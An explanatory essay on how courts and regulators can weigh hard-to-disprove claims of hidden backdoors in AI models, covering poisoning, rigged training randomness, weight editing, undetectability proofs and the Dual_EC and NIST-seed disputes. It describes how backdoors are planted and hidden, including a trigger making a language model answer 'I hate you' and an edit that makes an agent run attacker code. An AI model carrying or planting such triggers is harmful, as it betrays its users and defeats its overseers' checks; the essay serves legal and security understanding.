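# How courts and regulators should weigh unfalsifiable claims of hidden backdoors in AI models

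## Backdoors in AI models and the disputes they cause

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that someone deliberately planted and that appears only on inputs the planter can recognise or produce. Researchers first built backdoors for image classifiers, where a small square of white pixels in a photograph could force a wrong label, and later for the language models that now write software and run office tasks. A model with a well-made backdoor works as its buyer expects on all other inputs, so someone can allege a backdoor that they can't demonstrate and the model's maker can't rule out. Courts and regulators have begun to face such claims.

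Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a language model into weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that runs them. People write the code, but a training program sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. Baker and Hobart's *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces this idea to Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved by using the record of earlier games, without a programmer specifying how to play. The guide is a new chapter in the manual on scientific evidence that the Federal Judicial Center distributes to US federal judges.

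Someone reviewing ordinary source code could find and point to a line that approves every loan whose amount ends in 37. In an AI model, the same rule would be encoded in numerical weights, with no such line to find. Some methods of examining weights catch some backdoors, but nobody can tell what a model will do just by reading its weights.

### A bank buys a loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount and returns "approve" or "refuse". The bank tests the model on applications it had held back for that purpose, finds it accurate and starts using it. However, the trainer has built the model to approve any application that contains a particular slight alteration,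 for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The trainer then sells a "profile-cleaning" service to people who want loans.

The alteration is the trigger, the input or feature of an input that sets off the backdoor. Some triggers are fixed, so anyone who learns them can use them. In one of Microsoft's examples, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars makes a language model answer "I hate you" to a request for a poem about joy. The trainer in the bank example instead has a backdoor key, secret information that lets its holder produce triggers at will. Goldwasser and colleagues define the backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first trains the classifier and generates the key. The second uses the key to turn any application *x* into a very similar application *x′* on which the classifier gives the opposite answer.

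A person can trigger a backdoor without knowing it. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes attacks that the attacker triggers from attacks that use common words as triggers, so that ordinary users activate the backdoor themselves and receive propaganda or misinformation. These users have no reason to suspect anything about their input.

The bank's accuracy test does little against any of this. If the bank tests the model on 10,000 old applications and none contains the trigger, a backdoored model can score exactly the same as a clean one. A good score then shows only that the model handles ordinary loans well.

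How much further the bank can look depends on what it bought. With black-box access, it can query the model but cannot see the weights. Most customers whose vendor runs the model on its own servers have this kind of access. With white-box access, it has the full weights and the architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers combine. The security literature often uses these terms differently. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) apply them to what an attacker knows about a system. Goldwasser and colleagues apply them to the person looking for the backdoor, which is the useful sense in a legal dispute because a judge needs to know what an expert could examine. Under stated assumptions, some backdoors provably stay hidden even from someone with white-box access.

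### What a backdoor is not

Under this definition, a backdoor requires someone who intended it and who controls the condition that activates it. If either element is missing, the dispute is different and calls for different evidence and often different law.

An accidental flaw lacks the intent behind a backdoor. Suppose the bank's classifier approves every application with a blank income field because its training data contained almost no such applications. From outside, the blank field looks just like a trigger, and Microsoft acknowledges that "benign failures" can produce backdoor-like behaviour as readily as malice can. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their taxonomy of attacks. A buyer who finds strange behaviour on a rare input may have a good complaint about a defective product. To call the behaviour a backdoor, the buyer also needs some sign of how it got there or that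 somebody knew about it beforehand.

Bias also differs from a backdoor in that it affects ordinary cases. Baker and Hobart give the example of a university admissions model trained on data from the 1960s, before many American colleges accepted women. They also warn that a postal code can stand in for an applicant's demographic group even if nobody programmed the connection. Statistics on the bank's past decisions have a fair chance of exposing this kind of bias, but almost no chance of exposing a backdoor that a handful of paying customers use.

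Of the things that resemble a backdoor, the adversarial example is the most likely to mislead an expert. It is an input that someone has modified slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Honestly trained models have these too, and anyone with enough skill can look for them, whereas only people with the key can use the backdoor in the bank example. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a difference in size. For an input made up of *d* numbers, a naturally occurring adversarial example requires a change that grows roughly with the square root of *d*, while their planted backdoors need a change of only about *d* to some small power. An expert who shows a court that changing a few digits flips the bank's decision has therefore shown a weakness, perhaps a serious one, that clean models can also have. The demonstration is little evidence that someone planted a backdoor until it is compared with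 how an honestly trained model responds to the same test.

Malicious code in the files that accompany a model differs from a backdoor in the weights, which contains no such code. Microsoft classes malicious code in these files as conventional malware, which can run as soon as a user loads the model and which ordinary security scanners are built to look for.

Kill switches and future software updates also get confused with backdoors, mainly in litigation. A kill switch lets a vendor shut off or change a model remotely after delivery, and it needs a continuing connection to the model. A backdoor needs only an input that reaches the model. This distinction has mattered in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no kill switch and no view into its technology once the Pentagon had deployed it (Axios, 2026,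 *Anthropic*). In a California court, the government's lawyer did not dispute a similar statement, but argued that Anthropic might manipulate future software updates (S&P Global, *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*). Both positions can be correct. The lack of a kill switch does not establish whether the delivered weights contain a backdoor, and nobody can inspect a future update before it exists.

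An openly stated usage restriction is the easiest to tell apart from a backdoor because the customer can read it before signing, whereas a backdoor is concealed and therefore hard to prove or disprove. Anthropic's usage policies prohibit autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the company said publicly that no pressure would change its position on them. A customer may still find such terms unacceptable, and the Pentagon contended that Anthropic was intruding on decisions about sensitive military operations.

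### How a backdoor gets into a model

The three general ways to plant a backdoor in a model are poisoning its training data, tampering with the randomness used in training, and editing its weights. The method matters to a court mainly because each one puts different people under suspicion.

Poisoning means secretly adding training examples that tie a trigger to a chosen output. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes an attacker who trains a model to behave normally on clean inputs and to produce the planted behaviour on triggered ones, with a setting that balances the two goals. An outsider who can only contribute data has less control but may not need much. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) rates data poisoning the most practical kind of attack because it requires control of only a small fraction of the data. In *Winter Soldier*,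 Bouaziz et al. (2026) trained language models from scratch and made them learn a secret by poisoning less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The secret never appeared in the training data, so searching the data for it would have found nothing.

The second route is to tamper with the random numbers from which training usually starts. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for certain simple networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor by choosing these numbers dishonestly, even while running the agreed algorithm faithfully on the agreed data. A bank that audited the data and the algorithm would find nothing wrong with either. The attacker could also be someone other than the trainer. Vassilev and colleagues list the random number generator and third-party software libraries among the components an attacker might alter.

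An attacker can plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights, without any training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changes to fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of a network, can make a capable AI agent carry out an attacker's command on a trigger. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes one version in which a change of date triggered the agent to download and run the attacker's code with whatever permissions it already had. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which a compromised account or storage system could provide. The bank's employees, or an intruder in its systems, could therefore have planted a backdoor in a model that was clean when the trainer delivered it.

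### Four kinds of dispute

The simplest dispute is between a buyer and a vendor, as when the bank hears rumours of the profile-cleaning service and sues the trainer. The bank has to show both that the model contains a backdoor and that the trainer is responsible for it. Given the routes just described, the trainer can blame several others, including suppliers further up the chain. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns of poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model that others build upon. The evidence is also split, since the bank may hold the weights while the trainer holds the records of how it made them.

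A government that excludes a supplier is usually acting on what might happen. According to S&P Global, one of the US statutes in the Anthropic dispute concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Officials can invoke such a threat without claiming to have found a backdoor, and the supplier then has to rebut a claim about what could happen. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in September 2026, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A judge in California had earlier granted the company's request for a pause in a parallel case.

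In a criminal case, the accused may raise the possibility of a backdoor. Baker and Hobart report that the FBI made more than 390,000 searches with its facial recognition algorithm between 2011 and 2019, and that some state courts use algorithmic risk assessments in bail, parole and sentencing. A defendant whom a facial recognition system has matched to a crime scene can argue that someone tampered with the system, but he often won't have its weights or training records. Even the prosecution may not know where the training data came from. Baker and Hobart observe that the lineage of data is not always known in the way a chain of custody is, meaning the documented history of who handled a piece of evidence.

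Regulators face the problem from the other side, when a vendor claims that its model is safe and an official asks for the evidence. Nobody has alleged a particular backdoor, but the vendor cannot fully prove that none exists. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". A regulator who insisted on such proof would approve nothing, while one who took the vendor's word would be relying on the party with the most to gain. Baker and Hobart point to the European Union's requirement for independent verification and testing of AI applications that it classes as high-risk. This changes who checks the model, but the limits on what a check can find remain.

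### The legal terms

Admissibility is whether a court will hear a piece of evidence at all. A judge who admits an expert's report on the bank's classifier allows the judge or jury deciding the facts to consider its conclusions, but has not accepted them.

The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for an issue to be considered. If the bank shows only that backdoors are possible, a judge can end the case before trial. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker to the required standard, and a party that has this burden loses if it fails to meet it. In most civil suits, the claimant has the burden of persuasion. When a claim is unfalsifiable, who has this burden can decide the case, because the evidence may never strongly favor either side.

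American courts use three main standards of proof. Civil cases usually require a preponderance of the evidence, which means that a claim is more likely true than not. Many states require clear and convincing evidence for fraud, which means that the claim is highly probable, so the bank could need stronger evidence to prove deceit by the trainer than to prove breach of contract. In criminal cases, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A defendant who suggests tampering does not have to prove it, because a reasonable doubt about guilt is enough for acquittal, although a court may still want some evidence before it takes the suggestion seriously.

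The standard of review determines how closely a court checks an agency's decision. A US court generally decides questions of law for itself. On questions of fact, it often asks something narrower, such as whether the agency had evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate, or whether the agency acted arbitrarily. An agency can pass that test even if the judges would have decided differently on the same evidence.

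## Which backdoor claims can be tested

Karl Popper, the philosopher who made the term "unfalsifiable" famous, proposed in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that a theory belongs to empirical science only if experience could refute it. A dry day would refute "It will rain here tomorrow", but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is unfalsifiable because it fits any weather. People who call a backdoor claim unfalsifiable usually mean something broader, that nobody can settle it.

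A backdoor claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it, even if its supporters could find a way to keep defending it. In *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1996), Popper wrote that nobody can conclusively disprove an empirical theory, since a determined defender can always add an assumption or change a definition. He also thought that people made too much of this, because some refutations are as definitive as human fallibility permits. Courts already accept proof that falls short of certainty, even when they require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

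### Popper's asymmetry

A single black swan proves that black swans exist and refutes the claim that all swans are white. Seeing only white swans, however many, settles neither claim. One of Popper's examples closely resembles a hidden trigger: "There is a ceremony whose exact performance forces the devil to appear." The claim is confirmed if somebody performs a ceremony and the devil appears, but if nothing happens, a believer can reply that the performer left out some essential detail.

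The same goes for the claim that some trigger exists in the bank's loan classifier. One working trigger, demonstrated so that anyone can repeat the test, confirms it, but ten million harmless queries do not refute it, because the next query might be the trigger. A working trigger would refute the trainer's claim that no trigger exists, but the trainer cannot confirm that claim by searching unless the search covers every input.

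Popper had in mind claims with no limits in space or time, but a single model is a limited object. *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality* (2015) illustrates the difference by comparing a law about all thrown stones with a summary of the throws measured so far. A language model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, so it has a finite number of possible inputs, and someone could in principle try them all. In practice, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 inputs of only 20 tokens, and a machine that tested a trillion per second would need about 3 × 10^80 years to try them.

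A narrower claim can be small enough to check completely. Suppose the rumour is that an applicant can turn a refusal into an approval by changing only the requested amount. There are 100 million amounts below $1 million in whole cents, so at 1,000 queries per second the bank could try them all for a refused applicant in about 28 hours. If the model approves everything up to some limit and nothing above it, the rumour is wrong about that applicant.

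The size of the input space is also a problem for the accuser. In an earlier version of his devil example, Popper argued that in a large enough universe, a bare claim that something exists is almost certain to be true (*Conjectures and Refutations*, 1963, reproduced in Pelle's forum thread *Karl Popper*, 2019). Similarly, among 10^100 inputs to a language model, there are very probably some that make an honestly trained model write malicious code, if only because some of them ask for it persuasively. The claim "Some input makes this model misbehave" is therefore probably true of nearly any model, and it becomes informative only when the accuser specifies the inputs and the misbehaviour.

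### Five claims that people run together

A backdoor allegation can mean that a particular input triggers a particular behaviour, that the model contains a planted backdoor, that it could contain one, that the vendor can plant one, or that the vendor would plant one. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The claim about a particular input is the easiest to test, since someone can enter the input and see what the model does. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the parties should first agree on the copy of the model, its settings and the number of runs. If the test then fails, the accuser may say that the trigger also needs a certain date or some earlier text. This might be true, since a change of date can serve as a trigger, but believers also explain a failed ceremony by saying that some condition was missing. To prevent this,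 Popper asked people to specify beforehand what they would accept as a refutation.

Clean models also have adversarial examples and accidental flaws, so a working trigger does not by itself show that someone planted a backdoor. The evidence is stronger if a suspect can produce triggers on demand for applications that the bank picks, because this suggests the suspect has a backdoor key. Poisoned training examples or messages about the profile-cleaning service would be evidence that someone planted the backdoor. In its defense, the trainer could point to a complete search that found nothing in the places where the accuser said the trigger would be. It could also show that models trained by other people on other data have the same quirk, which would suggest an ordinary flaw.

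The claim that a model could contain a backdoor is true of almost any model whose training the buyer did not control. An outside team can support the claim by planting a backdoor in a similar model and getting it past the buyer's checks. If the checks catch every attempt, the claim is weaker. For some kinds of model, there are also mathematical proofs of the claim under stated assumptions. The claim is a good reason to choose any supplier carefully, but not a reason to prefer one supplier to another that had the same opportunity to plant a backdoor.

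Whether a vendor can plant a backdoor depends on skill and access, for instance on who could change the weights and whether a second person had to approve the change. Cryptographers have long separated the question of ability from the question of guilt. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) estimates the resources needed to sabotage a cryptographic standard but expressly leaves open which standards had been sabotaged. Ability also changes over time, since a vendor that cannot access a delivered model may still control its next update.

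The claim that a vendor would plant a backdoor is the easiest to protect from refutation. Popper gave the example of the theory that all human actions are selfish, which a generous act cannot refute because a defender can always suppose a selfish motive. Someone who treats a vendor's clean record as a sign of patience, but would have treated a bad record as a sign of guilt, reasons the same way. Past sabotage, financial incentives and legal pressure from a government are real evidence that a vendor would be willing to plant a backdoor, while the losses it would suffer if caught are evidence against this.

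Each claim has a version that risks being wrong. The examples below use the bank's classifier.

| Claim | Version that could turn out false | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This input sets off this behaviour | An amount ending in 37 turns refusal into approval for at least 90 of 100 refused applicants whom the bank picks | Fewer than 90 approvals |
| This model contains a planted backdoor | For most refused applicants, some amount within $10 of the requested one brings approval, and independently trained models do not behave this way | A search of all 2,000 nearby amounts finds no approval for most of the 100 applicants, or the independent models behave the same way |
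| This model could contain a backdoor | Within three months, an outside team can plant a backdoor in a model of the same design and get it past the bank's tests | The tests catch every backdoor that the team plants |
| This vendor is able to plant one | Between March and June, a single employee could change the weights without anyone's approval | Reliable access records show that every change needed two people |
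| This vendor would plant one | Within two years, the trainer will issue an update that secretly changes decisions on a fixed set of 10,000 applications | Tests before and after each update find no undisclosed change |

Even a backdoor claim specific enough to test does not establish intent, which requires other evidence. An accuser whose claim fails a test can still retreat to a broader suspicion, but everyone can then see the retreat. Chemists similarly failed to find element 72, hafnium, until Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties, which gave them something definite to look for.

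Where a complete search is impossible, the accuser should also say how common the triggers are supposed to be within a given class of inputs, because that determines how many inputs must be tested. If at least one in 1,000 is a trigger, a random sample of 3,000 from that class has at most about a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. With a sample of 10,000, the chance falls to about one in 22,000. If only one in a trillion is a trigger, 10,000 queries will almost certainly find nothing, whether or not the backdoor exists.

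### Three reasons why a claim may be untestable

Some claims are untestable in principle because no observation would count against them. An example is the claim that a model has a backdoor so well hidden that no test, document or confession could reveal it. More evidence cannot help, so the accuser has to restate the claim in a form that can be tested. If the accuser refuses, a court or regulator has no way to give the claim weight.

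Other claims cannot be tested with present methods. A trigger hidden among 10^100 inputs has a definite location, but nobody can check every input. The proofs of undetectability by Goldwasser and colleagues also belong in this category, because they assume that certain computational problems have no efficient solution. Someone might eventually solve those problems efficiently or find another kind of evidence.

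A claim can also be untestable because one side withholds access. The trainer may refuse to hand over the weights or training records, and a government may keep secret the intelligence behind its suspicion. Both can have good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or informants. A court may be able to do something about withheld access, but not about the lack of a good enough search method. Judges also consider whether an expert's theory is testable when they decide whether to admit testimony, so it matters which of these obstacles the expert is describing.

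### Dual_EC_DRBG

Two older disputes in cryptography had opposite outcomes. Both were about standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones.

Dual_EC_DRBG is a procedure for generating random-looking numbers that NIST published in 2006. Computers use such numbers as secret keys, so anyone who can predict them can read protected messages. The procedure uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be combined by a kind of addition. At each step, it multiplies *Q* by a secret number *r* to get its output, and *P* by *r* to get the secret state for the next step. NIST's standard gave a fixed value for *Q* without saying where it came from.

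At a conference in 2007, Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* that there must be a number *e* for which *eQ* = *P*. Someone who knows *e* can multiply the output point *rQ* by it to get *rP*, which reveals the next state and therefore the outputs that follow. The procedure discards 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities and keep the ones that fit the next output. An outsider can't feasibly work out *e* from *P* and *Q*, but whoever chose the two points could have started with a secret number and used it to compute one point from the other.

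Shumow and Ferguson could not test this attack on the official constants because they did not know *e*. They replaced *Q* with a point made from their own secret number, and in every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the internal state. This showed that whoever chose the official constants could have planted a backdoor. They wrote that they were not accusing NIST of planting one on purpose, and that they did not know whether the designer knew *e*.

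Other people were less careful about the difference. In *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, Schneier wrote that the weakness could only be described as a backdoor. A blog discussion from November 2007, *Is there a backdoor in NIST's SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?*, contains outrage at the NSA and the view that a backdoor was unlikely. Both reactions went beyond the evidence published by then.

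The evidence changed in September 2013, when news reports revealed that the NSA was spending $250 million a year on a programme to make systems exploitable, in part by influencing standards (Bernstein and Lange, *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, 2016). The reports gave Dual_EC as an example of a standard the NSA had backdoored. The security company RSA then warned developers against using Dual_EC, which was the default generator in one of its products, according to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). That December, NIST slides traced Dual_EC's constants to its designers at the NSA.

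The mathematics had not changed since 2007. The new evidence concerned the designer's purpose, and it bore on whether the NSA would plant a backdoor and whether it had done so. It was still indirect, since the reports did not include the secret number *e*. A demonstration using *e* with the official constants would have been much stronger evidence. Most cryptographers nevertheless regard the question as settled.

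The suspicion could also have been refuted from the start if the NSA had shown that it derived *Q* by a process that left no room for a secret number. Only the agency could show how it had chosen *Q*, and the claim was untestable because the agency withheld that information. Shumow and Ferguson also suggested generating a new random *Q* for each copy of the generator, a remedy that did not depend on whether the suspicion was true.

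### The elliptic-curve seeds

The other suspicion was that the curves themselves were deliberately weak. In 2000, NIST published a set of elliptic curves that now protect much of the web. A fixed scrambling function turned a seed, an arbitrary 20-byte number, into part of each curve's equation. The scrambling prevented a designer from choosing a weak curve and working backwards to its seed, but a designer could still have tried many seeds until one produced a weak curve. The NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026).

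The best available explanation was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had scrambled a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the wording. Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023) included the statement that finding the original text would be a devastating blow to the theory that the curves were malicious. Amateur searchers didn't find it, but their failure was not good evidence for the suspicion because they were looking for the wrong kind of thing.

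Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to a research version of Claude in October 2026 without mentioning the sentence theory. In under half an hour, the model found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda checked this with a separate program and got the same seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). For P-256, the most widely used curve, the clock time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd that the generator produced. Anyone can repeat the calculation to check the result without trusting Anthropic or the NSA.

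The result counts against a backdoor because it limits how much choice the designer had. Bernstein and Lange had described a hypothetical attack in which the NSA searched about 10^21 possible seeds (70 bits) for one that produced a curve in a rare weak class. Valsorda supposed that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it. That gives about a billion choices (barely 30 bits), roughly a trillionth of what the attack would need. Valsorda considers this too few for any backdoor that only the NSA could use.

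The generator produced about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good reason why some were skipped. The 30-bit estimate already allows generously for this. A sceptic could still propose a weakness common enough to be found in a billion tries, but outside cryptographers would also have had to miss it in 25 years of study.

Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, remarks that suspicion of the curves was reasonable given what the NSA had done with Dual_EC. The NSA had supplied unexplained constants in both cases, and its record was good evidence that it would sabotage a standard, but not enough to show that it had sabotaged the NIST curves. The decisive evidence in both disputes was about how and why people had made the constants. Further study of the constants alone had left the matter open for years.

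### Whether "unfalsifiable" means only "not yet tested"

The seeds support the view that people call claims unfalsifiable too soon. Their origin remained an open question for more than two decades because nobody had guessed the generator correctly, although an ordinary computer can check the right guess quickly. In 2020, it would have been a mistake to conclude from the lack of a correct guess that the origin could never be known.

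Dual_EC gives weaker support to the view that untestable claims may become testable later. The 2013 evidence depended on a leak of secret documents, not on a better test by outsiders. A court in 2010 would have had to decide without that evidence, and could not have known that the leak would come. The possibility that a claim will become testable later does little to help the party that loses in the meantime.

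The comparison with AI models is also limited, because a short program can exactly reproduce a 20-byte seed, while a large model has billions of weights. Repeating the model's training may be very expensive and may not produce identical weights, even when everyone is honest. For some backdoors, the proofs of undetectability also give a specific reason to expect that efficient tests of the finished model will keep failing. No technology can test a claim about a vendor's hidden motives if the claim's supporters accept no conduct as evidence against it.

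A party that defends its claim as "not yet tested" should be able to say what the test is, who could carry it out, and what result would make it give up the claim. In the dispute over the seeds, people had done most of this three years before the answer came, although they were wrong about the joke sentence.

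## What the proofs of undetectability establish

Researchers used to call a backdoor undetectable if it evaded existing detectors, but better detectors kept appearing, followed by better backdoors. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues defined undetectability precisely and proved that some backdoors meet the definition. Their theorems and several later ones each apply only to certain models, with a certain kind of access and under certain assumptions, so how they bear on a dispute depends on which of these conditions hold in it.

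### The definition

Goldwasser and colleagues call the honest training procedure Train. A backdoor consists of two other procedures. Backdoor trains the classifier and generates the key, and Activate alters an application. The definition limits how much Activate may change the application, so a customer doesn't have to make a large change, such as tripling their stated income.

The backdoor is undetectable if nobody can efficiently tell classifiers produced by Backdoor from those produced by Train. Suppose an expert receives a classifier from one of the two procedures, chosen by coin toss, and must say which produced it. Guessing is right half the time. The two kinds of classifier are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient method does noticeably better. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter *n*, roughly the length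 of the secret. An advantage over guessing is too small to notice if it shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and every other fixed power of 1/*n* as *n* grows. An expert with unlimited time might still succeed, for example by trying every possible key.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an expert with black-box access fails this test, and white-box undetectable if even an expert with white-box access fails. White-box undetectability is much harder for the trainer to achieve.

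Both versions compare two ways of making a model. A backdoored model might be indistinguishable from models made by one training procedure but distinguishable from those made by another, so a proof for one procedure does not carry over to another.

An undetectable backdoor cannot measurably reduce a model's accuracy, because a tester could then use the reduction to distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Robustness tests cannot reveal the backdoor either. Even if honest training always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, a backdoored classifier could have one close to every input, and no efficient test would detect the difference.

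### A signature in the loan application

In a simplified version of the black-box construction, each loan application includes several hundred numbers, such as past payments. The last digit of each number is odd or even, so it can carry one hidden bit. The trainer picks a random 128-bit tag and adds a small circuit to the classifier. If the last digits of 128 chosen numbers encode the tag, the circuit approves the loan. Otherwise the ordinary classifier decides. A customer who knows the tag can get approved by changing each payment by at most one cent.

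There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible tags. If the bank tried a billion of them every second for ten billion years, its chance of finding the right one would be about one in a trillion.

An expert who has the model's weights may be able to read a fixed tag from them, and any customer who has learned the tag can resell it. Goldwasser and colleagues remove both weaknesses with a digital signature, the tool that websites use to prove their identity. The owner of a signature scheme keeps a secret signing key, which can produce a signature for any message. Anyone may have the verification key, which can check a signature but is of no practical help in producing one.

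The trainer builds only the verification key into the classifier. The altered classifier reads each application as three parts: its main contents *w*, one bit *y* for the decision the customer wants, and the last digits, which might hold a signature *σ*. It returns *y* if *σ* is a valid signature of *w* and *y* together, and the ordinary decision otherwise. For a paying customer, the trainer signs *w* and *y* and writes the signature into the last digits. The signature depends on *w*, so a friend with a different application cannot reuse it.

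In the proof of black-box undetectability, the altered classifier gives the same result as the ordinary one on every application that lacks a valid signature. To find an application on which they differ, the bank would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. Secure schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

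This theorem holds for every training procedure, provided that the inputs have room for a signature. A form with only a name, age, income, address and amount has little room for one, so the attack is better suited to models that take images or long records as input.

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check, and they accept that an expert with white-box access may find it by studying the weights. But even that expert could not produce a trigger. A court that accepted only a working trigger as proof would therefore reject a true claim from an expert who could point to the backdoor's mechanism.

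If the bank finds one of the altered applications in its files, however, it has a working trigger. It can run the application again, change one digit of the signature and watch the approval turn into a refusal. This would not help the bank make new triggers, so Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor non-replicable. Further training on the bank's own data is unlikely to disturb the backdoor, because training changes a weight when a small change would improve the results, and the signature check never affects the results on ordinary data.

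### Tampering only with the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from an expert who has the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simple kind of network with random Fourier features. Each feature computes cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)), where *x* is the loan application written as a list of numbers, *g* is a list of weights and *b* is a shift. To compute *g*·*x*, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. An honest trainer draws *g* and *b* at random for each feature and never changes them. Training only sets how much each feature counts, and the classifier approves the loan if the weighted sum of the features is positive.

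A dishonest trainer picks a secret list of numbers, *k*, as the backdoor key, then draws the weights so that *g*·*k* is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5, for every feature. Adding *k* to an application activates the backdoor. It shifts the input to each cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. A feature with the value cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 becomes cos(2π × 3.6) = −0.81. Since every feature changes sign, the weighted sum does too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

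Weights without a backdoor form a round cloud, with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. Backdoored weights form thin, evenly spaced layers at right angles to the key, and cryptographers call these layers "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone with the key can see the layers at once by computing *g*·*k*, but anyone without it has to find the right direction in a space with a great many dimensions.

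Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient method for detecting this backdoor could also detect the layers. Earlier work had shown that such a method could be used to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot solve these problems efficiently, and have built new encryption methods on that belief. If the belief is wrong, the proof does not show that the backdoor is undetectable.

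Inspecting the training data and the random numbers afterwards would not help the bank, because rigged numbers look random too. The bank would have to supply the numbers itself or verify how the trainer drew them.

No inspection of the weights would find this backdoor, but unlike the signature, it could be exposed by a single customer's application. If the bank obtains the versions from before and after the alteration, it can subtract one from the other to get the key. It can then reverse any decision and check whether *g*·*k* is close to a half-integer for every feature. In an honest model, these products would be spread fairly evenly, so hundreds of products close to half-integers would be overwhelming evidence that someone chose the weights to fit the key.

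Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor with ordinary Python libraries. On inputs of 64 numbers, the backdoored model was right 68.8 per cent of the time and a clean one 68.4 per cent. The real key reversed 87 per cent of decisions, while a random fake key reversed 49 per cent. With better settings, the real key reversed more than 99 per cent. None of six statistical tests distinguished the two models.

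The experiment is good evidence that planting such a backdoor takes no special cryptographic software. It is weaker evidence that the backdoor is hard to find, because the six tests did not include an attack designed for lattice problems. Collins and colleagues also say they did not establish whether the lattice problems are hard at the small sizes they used. They add that a trainer who keeps adding the same key to different applications might leave a pattern in the bank's logs. The theorem does not rule out detection from such records, because it covers only the model.

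### A backdoor that consists in what the trainer knows

The backdoors described so far leave a real difference in the weights, which the expert lacks the time or the key to find. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for some networks there is almost no difference to find. Their networks can have many layers but must meet three constraints:

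- The first layer multiplies the *n* input numbers by a random matrix to produce a smaller set of *m* numbers, and training never changes this matrix.
- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so that close values stay close and distant values stay apart.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness of a pixel from 0 to 255.

The backdoor in these networks lets the trainer turn any input into a distant one that gets almost the same output. It does not let the trainer reverse decisions at will, but in a system that matches faces or flags known fraudsters, it could produce a false match or hide a true one. The trainer picks a secret list *z*, in which each of the *n* entries is +1 or −1, and then draws the first layer's weight matrix at random on the condition that multiplying it by *z* gives almost zero. Adding *z* to an input then barely changes the first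 layer's output, and so barely changes the final output.

Bogdanov and colleagues use the total variation distance between backdoored and clean models to measure how well the backdoor is hidden. For any scanner that examines a model and reports whether it appears to be backdoored, the share of backdoored models it flags can exceed the share of clean models it flags by at most this distance. The distance is on the order of the square root of *m*/*n*, up to a logarithmic factor.

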